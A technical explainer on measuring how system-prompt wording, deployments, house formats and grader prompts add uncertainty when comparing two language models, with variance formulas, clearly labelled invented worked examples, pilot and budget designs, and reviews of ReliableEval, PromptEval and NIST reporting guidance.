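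Adding deployments also guards against a ranking that depends on which products the evaluator chose. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found stable rankings when it averaged over 100 prompt variants for a fixed set of subjects, but the models' order varied more between subjects than between prompts. If deployments behave like subjects, the choice of products may affect a five-deployment evaluation more than the wording of each prompt does.

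The calculation doesn't hold if all the system prompts share a house format, meaning a common layout or skeleton, because the format's effect doesn't average out. If the format lowered model B's score by four points and raised model C's by two, an evaluator with 80 deployments would measure C's advantage under that format very precisely, but could still rank the two models in the wrong order for operators who lay out their prompts differently.

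## How can the effect of wording be separated from other noise?

If each deployment's system prompt is tested in only one wording, an evaluator can't tell how much of model A's lead over model B depends on that wording. Different requests or a second run might also have changed the lead. For some conclusions, the effect of wording isn't an error, so the evaluator has to decide which prompts the conclusion is about before measuring these effects.

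### Which prompts is the conclusion about?

The target of inference is the set of prompts and deployments that a conclusion covers. Suppose the cookware shop won't change its published system prompt, and the manager wants to know which model handles unforeseen requests better with that exact text. If a phrase in the prompt happens to help model A, A is the better choice for her shop. The effect of the wording is part of what she wants to measure, so it isn't an error.

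If she plans to rewrite the prompt every few months, she needs to know how the models compare across all the equivalent wordings she might use. Model A's advantage could disappear when she removes the phrase that produced it, so the effect of wording is now a source of error.

A retail group choosing one model for hundreds of different shops needs a broader estimate that covers all operators of a certain kind. The evaluator can test only some of the possible shops and wordings, and the choice of each adds error to the estimate.

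Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for test questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

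Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, while the same interval was about twice as wide as needed for those 99 problems.

### The variance of a lead

Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same requests and subtracts B's grade from A's each time. The average difference is A's measured lead. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is

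variance = σ²_D/D + σ²_W/(DV) + σ²_Q/(Dn) + σ²_e/(DnVR) + σ²_F/F

The evaluation has D deployments, V wordings of each, n requests per deployment, R repeats and F house formats. Each σ is a standard deviation of one model's lead over the other, so anything that raises both models' grades equally cancels out.

- σ_D is the variation in A's true lead between deployments. A may be much better than B as a language tutor but no better in a cookware shop.
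- σ_W is the variation between equivalent wordings of one deployment's prompt. It comes from the model-by-wording interaction, here for the difference between two models.
- σ_Q is the variation between requests to the same deployment. Every wording receives the same n requests, so adding wordings doesn't reduce this term.
- σ_e is the remaining variation. It combines chance differences between repeats with the request-by-wording effect, which arises when a wording helps A with the wine question but not with a request for a recipe.
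- σ_F is the variation between house formats, when every deployment uses each format.

The σ_e term makes repeats look more useful than they are. If a phrase reliably leads B to refuse the wine question, B will refuse it in every repeat. Suppose the request-by-wording effect makes up a fifth of σ²_e. By the formula, five repeats would cut this term to 20% of its original size, but the actual cut would be to 36%, because repeats don't reduce the request-by-wording fifth. The formula is exact with one repeat.

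The second term has DV in the denominator because each wording belongs to a single deployment, which statisticians call nesting. The second version of the cookware prompt doesn't correspond to the second version of the tutor's prompt. One may favour A and the other B, so their effects tend to average out as the evaluator adds deployments. Romanou and colleagues used a similar arrangement, with altered prompts nested within test questions. They treat the resulting estimate as an upper limit on the variance due to the alterations alone.

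One choice of house format affects every deployment, so the format isn't nested and its effect doesn't average out across deployments. The format term therefore has only F in its denominator. Messing likewise divides the main effect of prompt wording only by the number of prompt variants, because each variant applies to all the test items.

Messing showed the consequence with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses. He replaced the voters with grader models and calculated 95% intervals from one grader and one grading prompt. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the average result across all his graders and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for a single grader and prompt.

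### A worked example with invented values

The values below are invented because no one appears to have measured them for a gap-filling evaluation. They are proportions, so 0.06 means six percentage points. The evaluation has 20 deployments with 25 requests each, one wording per deployment and one repeat.

| Source of variation | σ | σ² | Divided by | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
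| Deployments | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 20 | 0.000320 |
| Wordings | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 20 | 0.000180 |
| Requests | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 500 | 0.000180 |
| Repeats and request-by-wording effect | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 500 | 0.000405 |

The contributions add up to 0.001085, and the square root gives a standard error of 0.033. An evaluator who treated the 500 requests as independent would add up the σ² column, divide by 500, take the square root and get a standard error of 0.025. That is too small because requests to the same deployment share a system prompt and a product.

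Neither figure includes the effect of the house format. If σ_F is 0.04 and all the prompts share one format, the format adds 0.0016 to the variance, more than the other four terms combined, and the standard error rises to 0.052. With 2,000 deployments in the same format, the standard error would still be 0.040.

The same 500 pairs of grades therefore give different standard errors for different targets. The table applies these standard errors to a six-point lead, like A's over B in the earlier example.

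| Target of inference | Standard error | 95% interval for a six-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| These 20 prompts as written | 2.4 points | 1.3 to 10.7 |
| The same operators' rewrites, in this format | 2.8 points | 0.6 to 11.4 |
| All operators of this kind who use this format | 3.3 points | −0.5 to 12.5 |
| All operators of this kind, in any format | 5.2 points | −4.2 to 16.2 |

The evaluator can conclude that A is better with these prompts, and probably with rewrites of them, but not that A is better for operators in general. With these values, treating the requests as independent gives nearly the right answer for these exact prompts, but it is more misleading for rewrites of them and most misleading for operators in general.

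### Running a pilot

An evaluator has to estimate the real values from a pilot that varies each source of error. The pilot could use 20 deployments, with three wordings of each system prompt and 25 requests per deployment. Both models would answer every request twice under every wording, so requests and wordings would be crossed within each deployment. This would take 3,000 responses from each model, or 6,000 if the evaluator also wrote every prompt in a second house format.

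The evaluator first computes A's lead under each wording of each prompt. These leads will differ even if wording has no effect, because each is an average over a limited number of responses. Suppose the values in the worked example are correct and the request-by-wording effect contributes 0.04 to σ²_e. The leads under different wordings of one prompt would then have a standard deviation of about nine points, although the true effect of wording is only six points.

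The next step is to subtract the noise. For each deployment, the evaluator puts the differences between A's and B's grades in a table with a row for each request and a column for each wording, then removes the row and column averages. The scatter that remains comes from repeat noise and the request-by-wording effect. On its own, it would give the wording leads a standard deviation of about seven points. The subtraction uses variances, so the calculation is

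0.00845 − 0.00485 = 0.0036

and the square root is 0.06, or six points. If the evaluator subtracted only the noise between repeats, the result would be about seven points, because the effects of wording on those particular 25 requests would remain. An evaluator who subtracted nothing, as with the fluctuation figure in *CreditAudit*, would report nine.

A second response to each request under each wording is needed to separate a reliable reaction to the wording from chance, because the two look the same in a single response. Other studies have the same limit. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) describes the last component of its model as the highest-order interaction "confounded with residual noise". *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which analyses disagreement between models scoring the same texts, also has a residual that combines chance with models' systematic differences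 in interpreting particular texts.

### What repeats can measure

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) developed a method for ordinary benchmarks that separates prediction noise, which comes from different responses to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. Wang estimates data noise by taking the variance of the average scores on each question and subtracting the part that prediction noise contributes to those averages.

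The correction matters when there are only a few repeats. In a test on competition mathematics with five responses per question, the uncorrected estimate of data noise for a difference between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The same bias affects every question, so adding questions doesn't remove it. An uncorrected estimate of wording variance would be biased in the same way.

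Wang also recommends comparing models question by question. If an evaluator compares only overall scores, two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, would need to differ by about 11 points to reach conventional statistical significance. Comparing them question by question reduces this to about eight points, and averaging over many repeats as well reduces it to between two and four.

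That gain depends on prediction noise being large. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that repeats could narrow the interval for a typical model's score by at most 14%. In a paired comparison, a hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels out, which can't happen when a single model is scored. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In Wang's tests on another programming benchmark, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8. A pilot should therefore use the same temperature as the main evaluation.

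Wang counts prompt formatting as one possible source of prediction noise. Treating it this way works if the evaluator picks a new format at random for each question. But Wang warns that the usual averaging fails when one random choice affects all the questions, as the starting seed for training a model does. Using one standard format for every question creates the same problem, and rerunning the evaluation in that format won't reveal it.

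### Fitting a mixed-effects model

Hand calculation becomes awkward when some responses are missing or deployments have different numbers of requests. A mixed-effects model estimates all the variances together. For this pilot, it would be

difference in grades = overall lead + deployment + wording + request + request-by-wording + repeat noise

with an extra term if the pilot includes several house formats. The overall lead is a fixed effect, a single number to estimate. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from wider populations whose variances it estimates. The usual method is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, which finds the variances that best explain the data after allowing for the fixed effects.

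In his total evaluation error framework, Messing treats test items and prompt variants as random because he wants to draw conclusions about others that an evaluator might have used. He treats models and temperatures as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. His model also includes interactions between pairs of factors, such as prompt and model. After estimating the variances, he divides each by the number of items, prompts, models or repeats over which a proposed evaluation would average, much as in the formula for A's lead.

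Such a linear model only approximates pass-or-fail grades, because a pass rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Keller and colleagues instead use generalized linear mixed models, which model the odds of passing. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that the method could estimate generalized accuracy correctly and measure uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression model. The method depends on more assumptions about the data, though evaluators can check some of them.

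The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. The models were more consistent on repeated questions about simple tables than on repeated questions about logical validity, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator studying system prompts would have to add a wording term to this analysis. The estimated variances would be on the log-odds scale, so the evaluator would need to convert them to percentage points before using them in the formula for A's lead.

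### Why estimates from a few wordings are weak

Even with a good statistical model, three phrasings are too few to estimate precisely how much scores vary with phrasing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated 200 studies in which a grader scored 210 responses under three phrasings of its instructions. In one scenario, the true variance due to phrasing was 0.175. The estimates averaged 0.177, but their standard deviation was 0.183, so a single study could easily have found almost no variance or twice the true amount.

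Collecting more responses hardly improves the estimate of how much results vary between phrasings, because the study still has only three phrasings. Estimating their average leaves two independent pieces of information, or degrees of freedom, for estimating the variance. The standard error of a variance estimate is roughly the variance multiplied by √(2/degrees of freedom), so with two degrees of freedom it is about as large as the variance itself.

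The pilot does better because its wordings are nested, so each of the 20 deployments contributes two degrees of freedom, for a total of 40. But the evaluator has to estimate the wording variance by subtracting noise from a total more than twice as large, so the estimate of 0.0036 would have a standard error of about 0.0019. The true standard deviation could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to nearly nine points.

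Subtraction can produce a negative variance when the leads for different wordings happen to be close together. Software usually reports this as zero, but an estimate of zero doesn't show that wording has no effect. The pilot estimates only the average wording variance across deployments, so it can't show whether the cookware prompt is unusually sensitive to wording.

The effect of house formats is even harder to estimate. With one format, the evaluator can't estimate σ_F, however many deployments there are. With two, the evaluator can see whether the lead changed between them, but has only one degree of freedom for estimating how much it would change in others.

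### Noise from the grader's prompt

If a grader model also reads the system prompt, rewording the prompt can change the grading as well as the responses. An evaluator can separate the two effects by grading each set of responses twice, once with each wording in the grader's instructions. The invented pass rates below split the earlier fall in model A's score, from 80 to 72, into these two effects.

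| | Grader reads original prompt | Grader reads rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to original prompt | 80 | 77 |
| Responses to rewrite | 75 | 72 |

A's score falls five points down either column because its responses changed, and another three across either row because the grader became stricter. If the wordings are equivalent, the same responses should pass under both, so the three-point drop is a grading error.

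The grader's own instructions can also add noise. Messing measured this with items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. He had three grader models judge whether the same 141 responses from four models were safe, using several versions of the grading prompt. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate, and the grading prompt's wording for less than 0.5%. The interaction between prompt and grader accounted for another 12.4%.

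Rewording the prompt affected the graders differently, and those effects partly cancelled in the average, so the small figure for wording doesn't mean that each grader was insensitive to it. An evaluator who used only one grader would get no such cancellation. Messing's decomposition also leaves out the interaction between the tested model and the grader, which matters most for a ranking. A prompt that makes a grader harsher on chatty responses could change the order of the models, whereas one that makes it harsher on every model lowers all the scores.

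Before attributing changed grades to wording, evaluators need to measure how much grades vary when the prompt stays the same. When Subasic and colleagues ran the same grading prompts five times at a temperature near zero, agreement between runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of ratings. Rewording the prompts at that temperature reduced average agreement to between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the quality being graded. But at a temperature of 0.7, agreement was only 0.39 even with the wording unchanged. An evaluator who reworded a prompt at that temperature and saw similar agreement couldn't attribute the disagreement to the wording.

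Perfect agreement between repeated runs doesn't rule out an effect of wording either. In a small pilot by Zhu, a grader gave 20 responses the same scores on both runs. But a grader can be perfectly consistent under each of three phrasings and still score the same responses differently from one phrasing to the next.

If the evaluator uses the same grading prompt for every deployment, the prompt's effect on A's lead, like that of a house format, doesn't shrink as deployments are added. Using several graders and grading prompts reduces this effect, but only where their errors differ. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate lessons from primary school mathematics classes and compared the ratings with pupils' learning gains. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and the models shared much of the rest.

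### Noise from the tested model's prompt

In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the prompts that varied were those given to the tested models, and an answer key rather than a grader determined the scores. Differences between questions within the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance in the overall estimate, while wording accounted for 2.7%.

These percentages also depend on the size of the test. Messing used 200 questions, and if he had used more, the choice of questions would have contributed less error and the same prompt effect would have made up a larger share of the total. When he repeated the analysis on the log-odds scale, the prompt terms' share was 6.1%. Neither this analysis nor the one with AILuminate varied an operator's system prompt, so an evaluator can't get an estimate of σ_W from either.

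Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on computer tasks, came closer to varying system prompts. Each model runs inside a harness, a program that supplies its system prompt and tools and controls how it works through a task. Using results for 17 models under six harnesses, Messing estimated that the interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the effects on two models are independent, the difference between those effects has a standard deviation of about five points, slightly more than the invented σ_F of four.

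The published intervals counted only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals separated none of the pairs. A house format may well have a smaller effect than a harness, which changes much more than wording or layout. But all deployments with the same house format share its effect, just as all tasks run under one harness share the effect of that harness.

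## How many wordings are enough?

The number of wordings needed depends on the evaluation. If the conclusion concerns operators in general, one wording per deployment can be the best choice when it lets the evaluator test more deployments. A shop that keeps rewriting its own prompt may need to test ten. If all the system prompts share a house format, even a hundred wordings in that format won't remove its effect. An evaluator can compare designs before running one by putting the estimated variances into the formula for A's lead. Messing calls this comparison a D-study, a term from generalizability theory.

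### Adding wordings to the same deployments

The table uses the invented variances from the worked example and leaves out the format term. Each of the 20 deployments has 25 requests, and each model answers every request once under every wording.

| Wordings per deployment | Responses per model | Standard error of A's lead | Lead with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.3 points | 9.2 points |
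| 3 | 1,500 | 2.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2.4 points | 6.6 points |

The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, which is about how large the true lead must be for an 80% chance of detecting it. A lead is detected when its 95% interval excludes zero, which happens when the measured lead is more than about two standard errors. If the true lead were exactly two standard errors, the measured lead would fall below that threshold by chance half the time.

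Moving from one wording to three helps noticeably, but adding more helps only a little. About two-thirds of the initial improvement comes from the σ_e term, which shrinks because there are three times as many responses. Even with unlimited wordings, the deployment and request terms would keep the standard error at 2.2 points, and the evaluation would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point lead.

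### Spending the same budget on deployments

Doubling the original 500 responses per model gives the evaluator several choices.

| Design with 1,000 responses per model | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 deployments, 25 requests, one wording, two repeats | 3.0 points |
| 20 deployments, 50 requests, one wording | 2.8 points |
| 20 deployments, 25 requests, two wordings | 2.8 points |
| 40 deployments, 25 requests, one wording | 2.3 points |

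The design with 40 deployments does best because doubling the deployments halves all four terms in the formula, while doubling the wordings halves only two. If the conclusion is meant to cover operators in general, adding wordings is never more precise than adding deployments for the same number of responses, whatever the variances are.

Adding deployments to an evaluation averages out wording effects because each deployment has its own system prompt. Forty prompts with one wording each include 40 separate wording effects, and so do 20 prompts with two wordings each, so both designs average out wording effects equally well.

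Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Within a single subject, most models' accuracy differed by around 10 points, on average, between the best and worst templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. But Gemma-7B-it did best with much the same templates in many subjects (its Kendall's W was 0.45, notably higher than any other model's), so adding subjects would do less to remove a template's effect for a model like that.

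Evaluators can run out of new questions. In a simulation based on MMLU, Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls to a model. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design guided by a pilot. Asking as many different questions as possible worked well until all 200 had been used, after which more calls with the same prompt couldn't reduce the error. The guided design also used all the questions first, but it then added prompt variants, and when the number of calls was large, its error was about half that of using a single prompt.

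A new deployment also costs more than a new wording. The evaluator has to invent a product, write requests that its prompt doesn't cover, and find out what the operator would accept. If that costs c times as much as adding one wording and collecting the responses to it, the most efficient number of wordings per deployment is

V = √( c × (σ²_W + σ²_e/n) / (σ²_D + σ²_Q/n) )

With the invented values and 25 requests per deployment, this comes to about 1.08 × √c. The best number of wordings is therefore two if a deployment costs four times as much as a wording, three if it costs nine times as much, and five only if it costs about 20 times as much.

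The evaluator can test more wordings without collecting more responses by writing five wordings of each prompt and dividing the 25 requests among them, so that each wording receives five. With 20 deployments and the original 500 responses, this reduces the standard error from 3.3 to 3.1 points. However, comparing wordings that received different requests gives a much poorer estimate of the wording variance, so this arrangement suits the main evaluation better than the pilot.

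### When every prompt shares a format

The advice to add deployments no longer holds when they share a house format. The standard error for 20 deployments with one wording each is 5.2 points, including the invented format effect of four points. Using ten wordings per deployment in the same format reduces it only to 4.6, and using 80 deployments instead reduces it to 4.3.

Using four formats does better than either, at 3.9 points, without any extra responses. The evaluator sends about a quarter of each deployment's requests under each format, for example plain paragraphs, a bulleted list, sections with headings, and text between XML tags. The smallest lead that the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting falls from 14.5 points to 10.8. The formula treats the formats as a random sample of those operators use, so four slightly different bullet styles would be little better than one.

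An evaluator could go further and have a different person lay out each deployment's prompt without a template. If the 20 layouts were independent, their effects would average out almost as wording effects do, and the standard error would be 3.4 points. The prompts would probably also be more like those of real operators, who don't share a template either.

### A shop that keeps rewriting its prompt

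The cookware shop's manager wants to know which model will do better in her shop as she revises the prompt, so testing new deployments doesn't help her. The variation between deployments drops out of the formula, but her estimate also no longer averages over 20 prompts. With 500 requests, each answered under every wording, the standard error of the difference between the models is 6.5 points with one wording, 3.1 with five and 2.4 with ten. For an 80% chance of detection, one model's lead must be about 18, 9 or 7 points, respectively.

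She can get most of this benefit without more responses. If she divides the 500 requests among ten wordings, 50 each, the standard error is 3.1 points, about the same as with five wordings and 2,500 responses. If she never changes the prompt, she only needs to test her current wording.

These figures concern the average over possible wordings. A manager who worries about an occasional bad rewrite needs to test more wordings. In *CreditAudit*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored far lower on one benchmark with two of the ten system prompts. If a fifth of a shop's possible wordings had such an effect, five wordings chosen at random would miss all the bad ones 33% of the time, and ten would miss them all 11% of the time. If only one wording in 20 were bad, she would need to test 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one.

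### ReliableEval: resampling until the average settles

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a way to find the number of prompts from data. They imagine the set of all changes to a benchmark's prompts that preserve the meaning, and call an evaluation with n randomly chosen prompts reliable if

P( |estimate from n prompts − value over all prompts| > ε ) < δ

An evaluation needs enough wordings to estimate both the model's average score and the variance of its scores across prompts to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With the suggested values of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the estimated average should be within one percentage point of the true one at least 90% of the time.

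Nobody can run every possible prompt, so the method estimates n in steps:

1. Choose ε and δ, and list the kinds of change to allow. For multiple-choice questions, Lior and colleagues varied the instruction's phrasing, the order of the answer options, their labels and the separators between them.
2. Run one reference model, preferably a cheap one, on a large number of random prompts. They used 100, and treated the results as if they covered every prompt.
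3. For each smaller number n, draw many sets of n prompts from the 100 and record how far each set's average and variance fall from those of the full 100.
4. Find the smallest n at which the middle 90% of these deviations all lie within ε.
5. Run every model on that many randomly chosen prompts and report the spread of its scores as well as the average.

Lior and colleagues tested this on five models with MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and SimpleQA. They found that the number of prompts needed depends on both the model and the benchmark. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each model's GPQA-Diamond scores. The last two columns give the number of prompts that would put the average within one point of its true value 90% of the time. They use a simpler calculation than the paper's, (1.645 × standard deviation / ε)², where ε is one point.

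| Model | Average on GPQA-Diamond | Standard deviation | Prompts needed, GPQA-Diamond | Prompts needed, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 3.0 points | 24 | 1 or 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 3.2 points | 27 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 7.1 points | 138 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 2.0 points | 11 | 1 or 2 |
| Grok-3 | 47% | 1.7 points | 8 | 3 |

The same standard of reliability thus requires anywhere from one prompt to well over a hundred. DeepSeek's figure may be a poor measure of its sensitivity to phrasing, though. Its average score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the scoring may have missed some of its answers because of their format.

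The choice of reference model matters a good deal. Lior and colleagues found that the number of prompts the small Llama-3.1-8B needs is a safe upper limit for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so using the small model as the reference would reduce the computation required. But Llama-3.3-70B, the reference in their main experiment, would be a poor guide to how many prompts DeepSeek needs. With the 27 prompts that Llama-3.3-70B needs, DeepSeek's average could easily be off by more than two points.

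The method also can't return a number above 100 when the reference run has only 100 prompts. As n approaches 100, each smaller set contains nearly all the prompts it is compared with, so the deviations shrink to zero whether or not 100 prompts are enough. If DeepSeek were the reference, the procedure would give around 60 prompts instead of 138. The variance requirement adds little protection, because the largest variance reported was 0.0051 and even an estimate of zero would pass with a tolerance of 0.01.

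Some of the reported variation comes from the choice of questions rather than the prompts. For SimpleQA, each resampling also drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. That alone would produce most or all of the variance reported for four of the five models. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a standard deviation of seven points.

To use ReliableEval for gap-filling, an evaluator would replace a single model's score with A's lead over B, and treat each resampling as a complete rewrite of all 20 system prompts. With the invented values, the lead would vary between rewrites with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, including the noise in the responses. The evaluator would need 16 rewrites to put the average lead within one point of its true value. The result would meet Lior and colleagues' definition, which treats the benchmark as fixed. But as an estimate for operators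 in general, the average lead would still have a standard error of 2.3 points. That is no better than testing 40 deployments in one wording each, which would require an eighth as many responses.

Lior and colleagues note that an evaluator who can't run the recommended number of prompts can run fewer and accept a wider margin or lower confidence. Evaluators can therefore use the method both to choose the size of an evaluation and to find out how precise a smaller one would be.

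### PromptEval: filling in a grid

PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, reduces the testing needed to cover a fixed list of prompts. In a grid with a row for each of 100 templates and a column for each question, it collects responses for a small fraction of the cells and predicts the rest.

In its simplest version, each template i has an ease θ_i and each question j a difficulty β_j, and the chance of a correct answer is

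P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

This is the Rasch model, which educational testers use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. Suppose the responses suggest that template 2 halves the odds of a correct answer compared with template 1. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with template 1, its odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1 with template 2, so PromptEval predicts 67% even if nobody has tried that question with template 2. Each response helps to estimate both the difficulty of its question across all templates and the ease of its template across all questions.

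PromptEval spreads its sample evenly by repeatedly picking a template with the fewest responses so far and pairing it with one of the least-used questions. It then fits the model by logistic regression, uses it to fill in the missing cells and calculates each template's average. More elaborate versions also use features of the templates, such as line breaks and colons or a sentence embedding, so that responses to one template can improve the estimates for similar ones.

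On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using only as many responses as it takes to run two templates in full, about 2% of the total. The extremes of the distribution, which include the scores of the worst wordings, took more responses to estimate than the middle. PromptEval's advantage over averaging the available responses shrank when Maia Polo and colleagues kept only 20 templates.

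The formula assumes that switching templates changes the odds of success by the same factor for every question. This may not hold for uncovered requests. Suppose a model handles the wine question acceptably 90% of the time under one cookware prompt and 50% under an equivalent rewrite, while a question about recipes goes from 50% to 90%. The two wordings are equally good on average, so the Rasch model, fitted to all four results, would predict 70% for all four and be wrong by 20 points each time. With a full grid, the errors cancel in the averages. With only a few responses per wording, a wording that happened to be tested on more of the questions it suits would look better than it is. The proof that PromptEval's estimates approach the true values also assumes that the statistical model describes the data correctly.

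An evaluator can check this assumption in the pilot by hiding a random part of the grid and predicting it from the rest, then comparing predicted and actual pass rates for each kind of request, such as requests an operator would want the assistant to decline. Running some cells more than once would show whether the remaining prediction errors are consistent or due to chance.

PromptEval also has less data to pool in gap-filling evaluations. Each wording belongs to a single deployment, so the evaluator has to estimate separately how easy each one makes the task, using perhaps 25 requests. House formats suit the method better because the same format applies to every deployment. An evaluator could use PromptEval to compare dozens of layouts with a modest number of test runs, provided each layout has roughly the same effect across requests.

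### Choosing a design and stopping

Combining these methods gives a workable procedure:

1. Decide which operators and prompts the conclusion covers, and the smallest lead that would affect a decision.
2. Run a pilot with several wordings per deployment, at least two formats and some repeats, and estimate the variances after subtracting noise.
3. Calculate the standard error and cost of each affordable design. Repeat the calculation with a larger wording variance, because the pilot's estimate is rough.
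4. Choose the cheapest design that is likely to detect the lead that matters. Set a maximum number of wordings and write down the stopping rule.
5. Add wordings in complete rounds, with one new wording for every deployment and all the models tested on it.
6. Stop when further wordings are unlikely to change the conclusion, or at the maximum.

The third step may show that uncertainty in the estimate hardly matters. If the standard deviation between wordings were nine points instead of six, testing 40 deployments in one wording each would still give a smaller standard error than testing 20 in two wordings each (2.6 points versus 3.0). For the single shop, the same change would raise the standard error with one wording from 6.5 to 9.3 points, so a larger pilot might be worth paying for. Messing also found rapidly diminishing returns when analysing the safety benchmark AILuminate. Compared with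 one grading prompt and one grader, using three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

The last step uses only the part of the standard error that more wordings could remove. With three wordings for each of 20 deployments, the wording and σ_e terms contribute 1.4 points. If the plan allows up to five rounds with a check after each, a standard correction for repeated checks raises the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors to about 2.4, which gives a margin of 3.4 points. A six-point lead is well outside that margin, so more wordings would be unlikely to reverse it on these deployments, and any remaining money should go on new deployments. A two-point lead could still reverse, so the evaluator runs another round. If the lead is still inside the margin after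 the fifth round, the evaluator concludes that the evaluation can't separate the two models.

The correction matters because an evaluator who stops as soon as a preferred result appears can find a lead where none exists. Suppose models A and B are equally good for the cookware shop, and an evaluator adds one wording at a time, stopping as soon as the ordinary 95% interval for the difference between them excludes zero. Ignoring the small error from the choice of requests, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is 5% after one wording, about 14% by the fifth and 19% by the tenth. An evaluator who stops only when A is ahead will make fewer false claims, but all of them will favour A.

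Discarding unfavourable wordings is worse. According to Messing, the expected gain from reporting the best of K results is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, that average is 1.54. If A's lead varies with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across complete rewrites of the 20 prompts, an evaluator who tried ten such rewrites and kept the best for A would, on average, report a 3.7-point lead over an equally good model.

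## What should an evaluation report about wording?

An evaluator who tries ten rewrites of a system prompt and publishes only the one that favours model A can present the result as an ordinary score with a 95% confidence interval. Readers can spot the problem only if they know how many wordings the evaluator tried and how each model scored under every one, which evaluators seldom publish.

### What evaluators publish now

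Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three studies that used language models to label data. None of the benchmarks estimates how much of the variation in its scores comes from the prompt, though AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish intervals that account for the choice of test items. He also points out that SWE-bench, which tests models on real software faults, and Tau-bench, which tests customer service agents, give scores with no interval. MLE-bench and PaperBench give a standard error that covers only repeated runs of the same items.

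Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. According to Messing, OpenAI calculates the confidence intervals in its system cards by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". These intervals account for chance differences between attempts, but not for differences caused by the prompt's wording. Messing's survey didn't cover system cards, so it doesn't show how often developers test an operator's prompt in more than one wording.

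Developers sometimes use only one wording and don't report it. Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the papers introducing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't disclose their instruction templates.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, analysing the results and reporting them. The comment period closed on 31 March. It's unclear whether NIST has since finalised it, but international guidance published in July still cited the draft.

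*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes much of the draft's relevant text. In the draft, NIST discusses prompt sensitivity and sensitivity analyses, and asks evaluators to document their settings. In its statistical advice, NIST names two sources of variation, the randomness of responses and the choice of test items. It warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format, although changes in format "may introduce random or systematic variations". It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as averages, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. An evaluator could apparently follow this advice and still publish an interval that doesn't include variation from wording, as long as the claim was suitably qualified.

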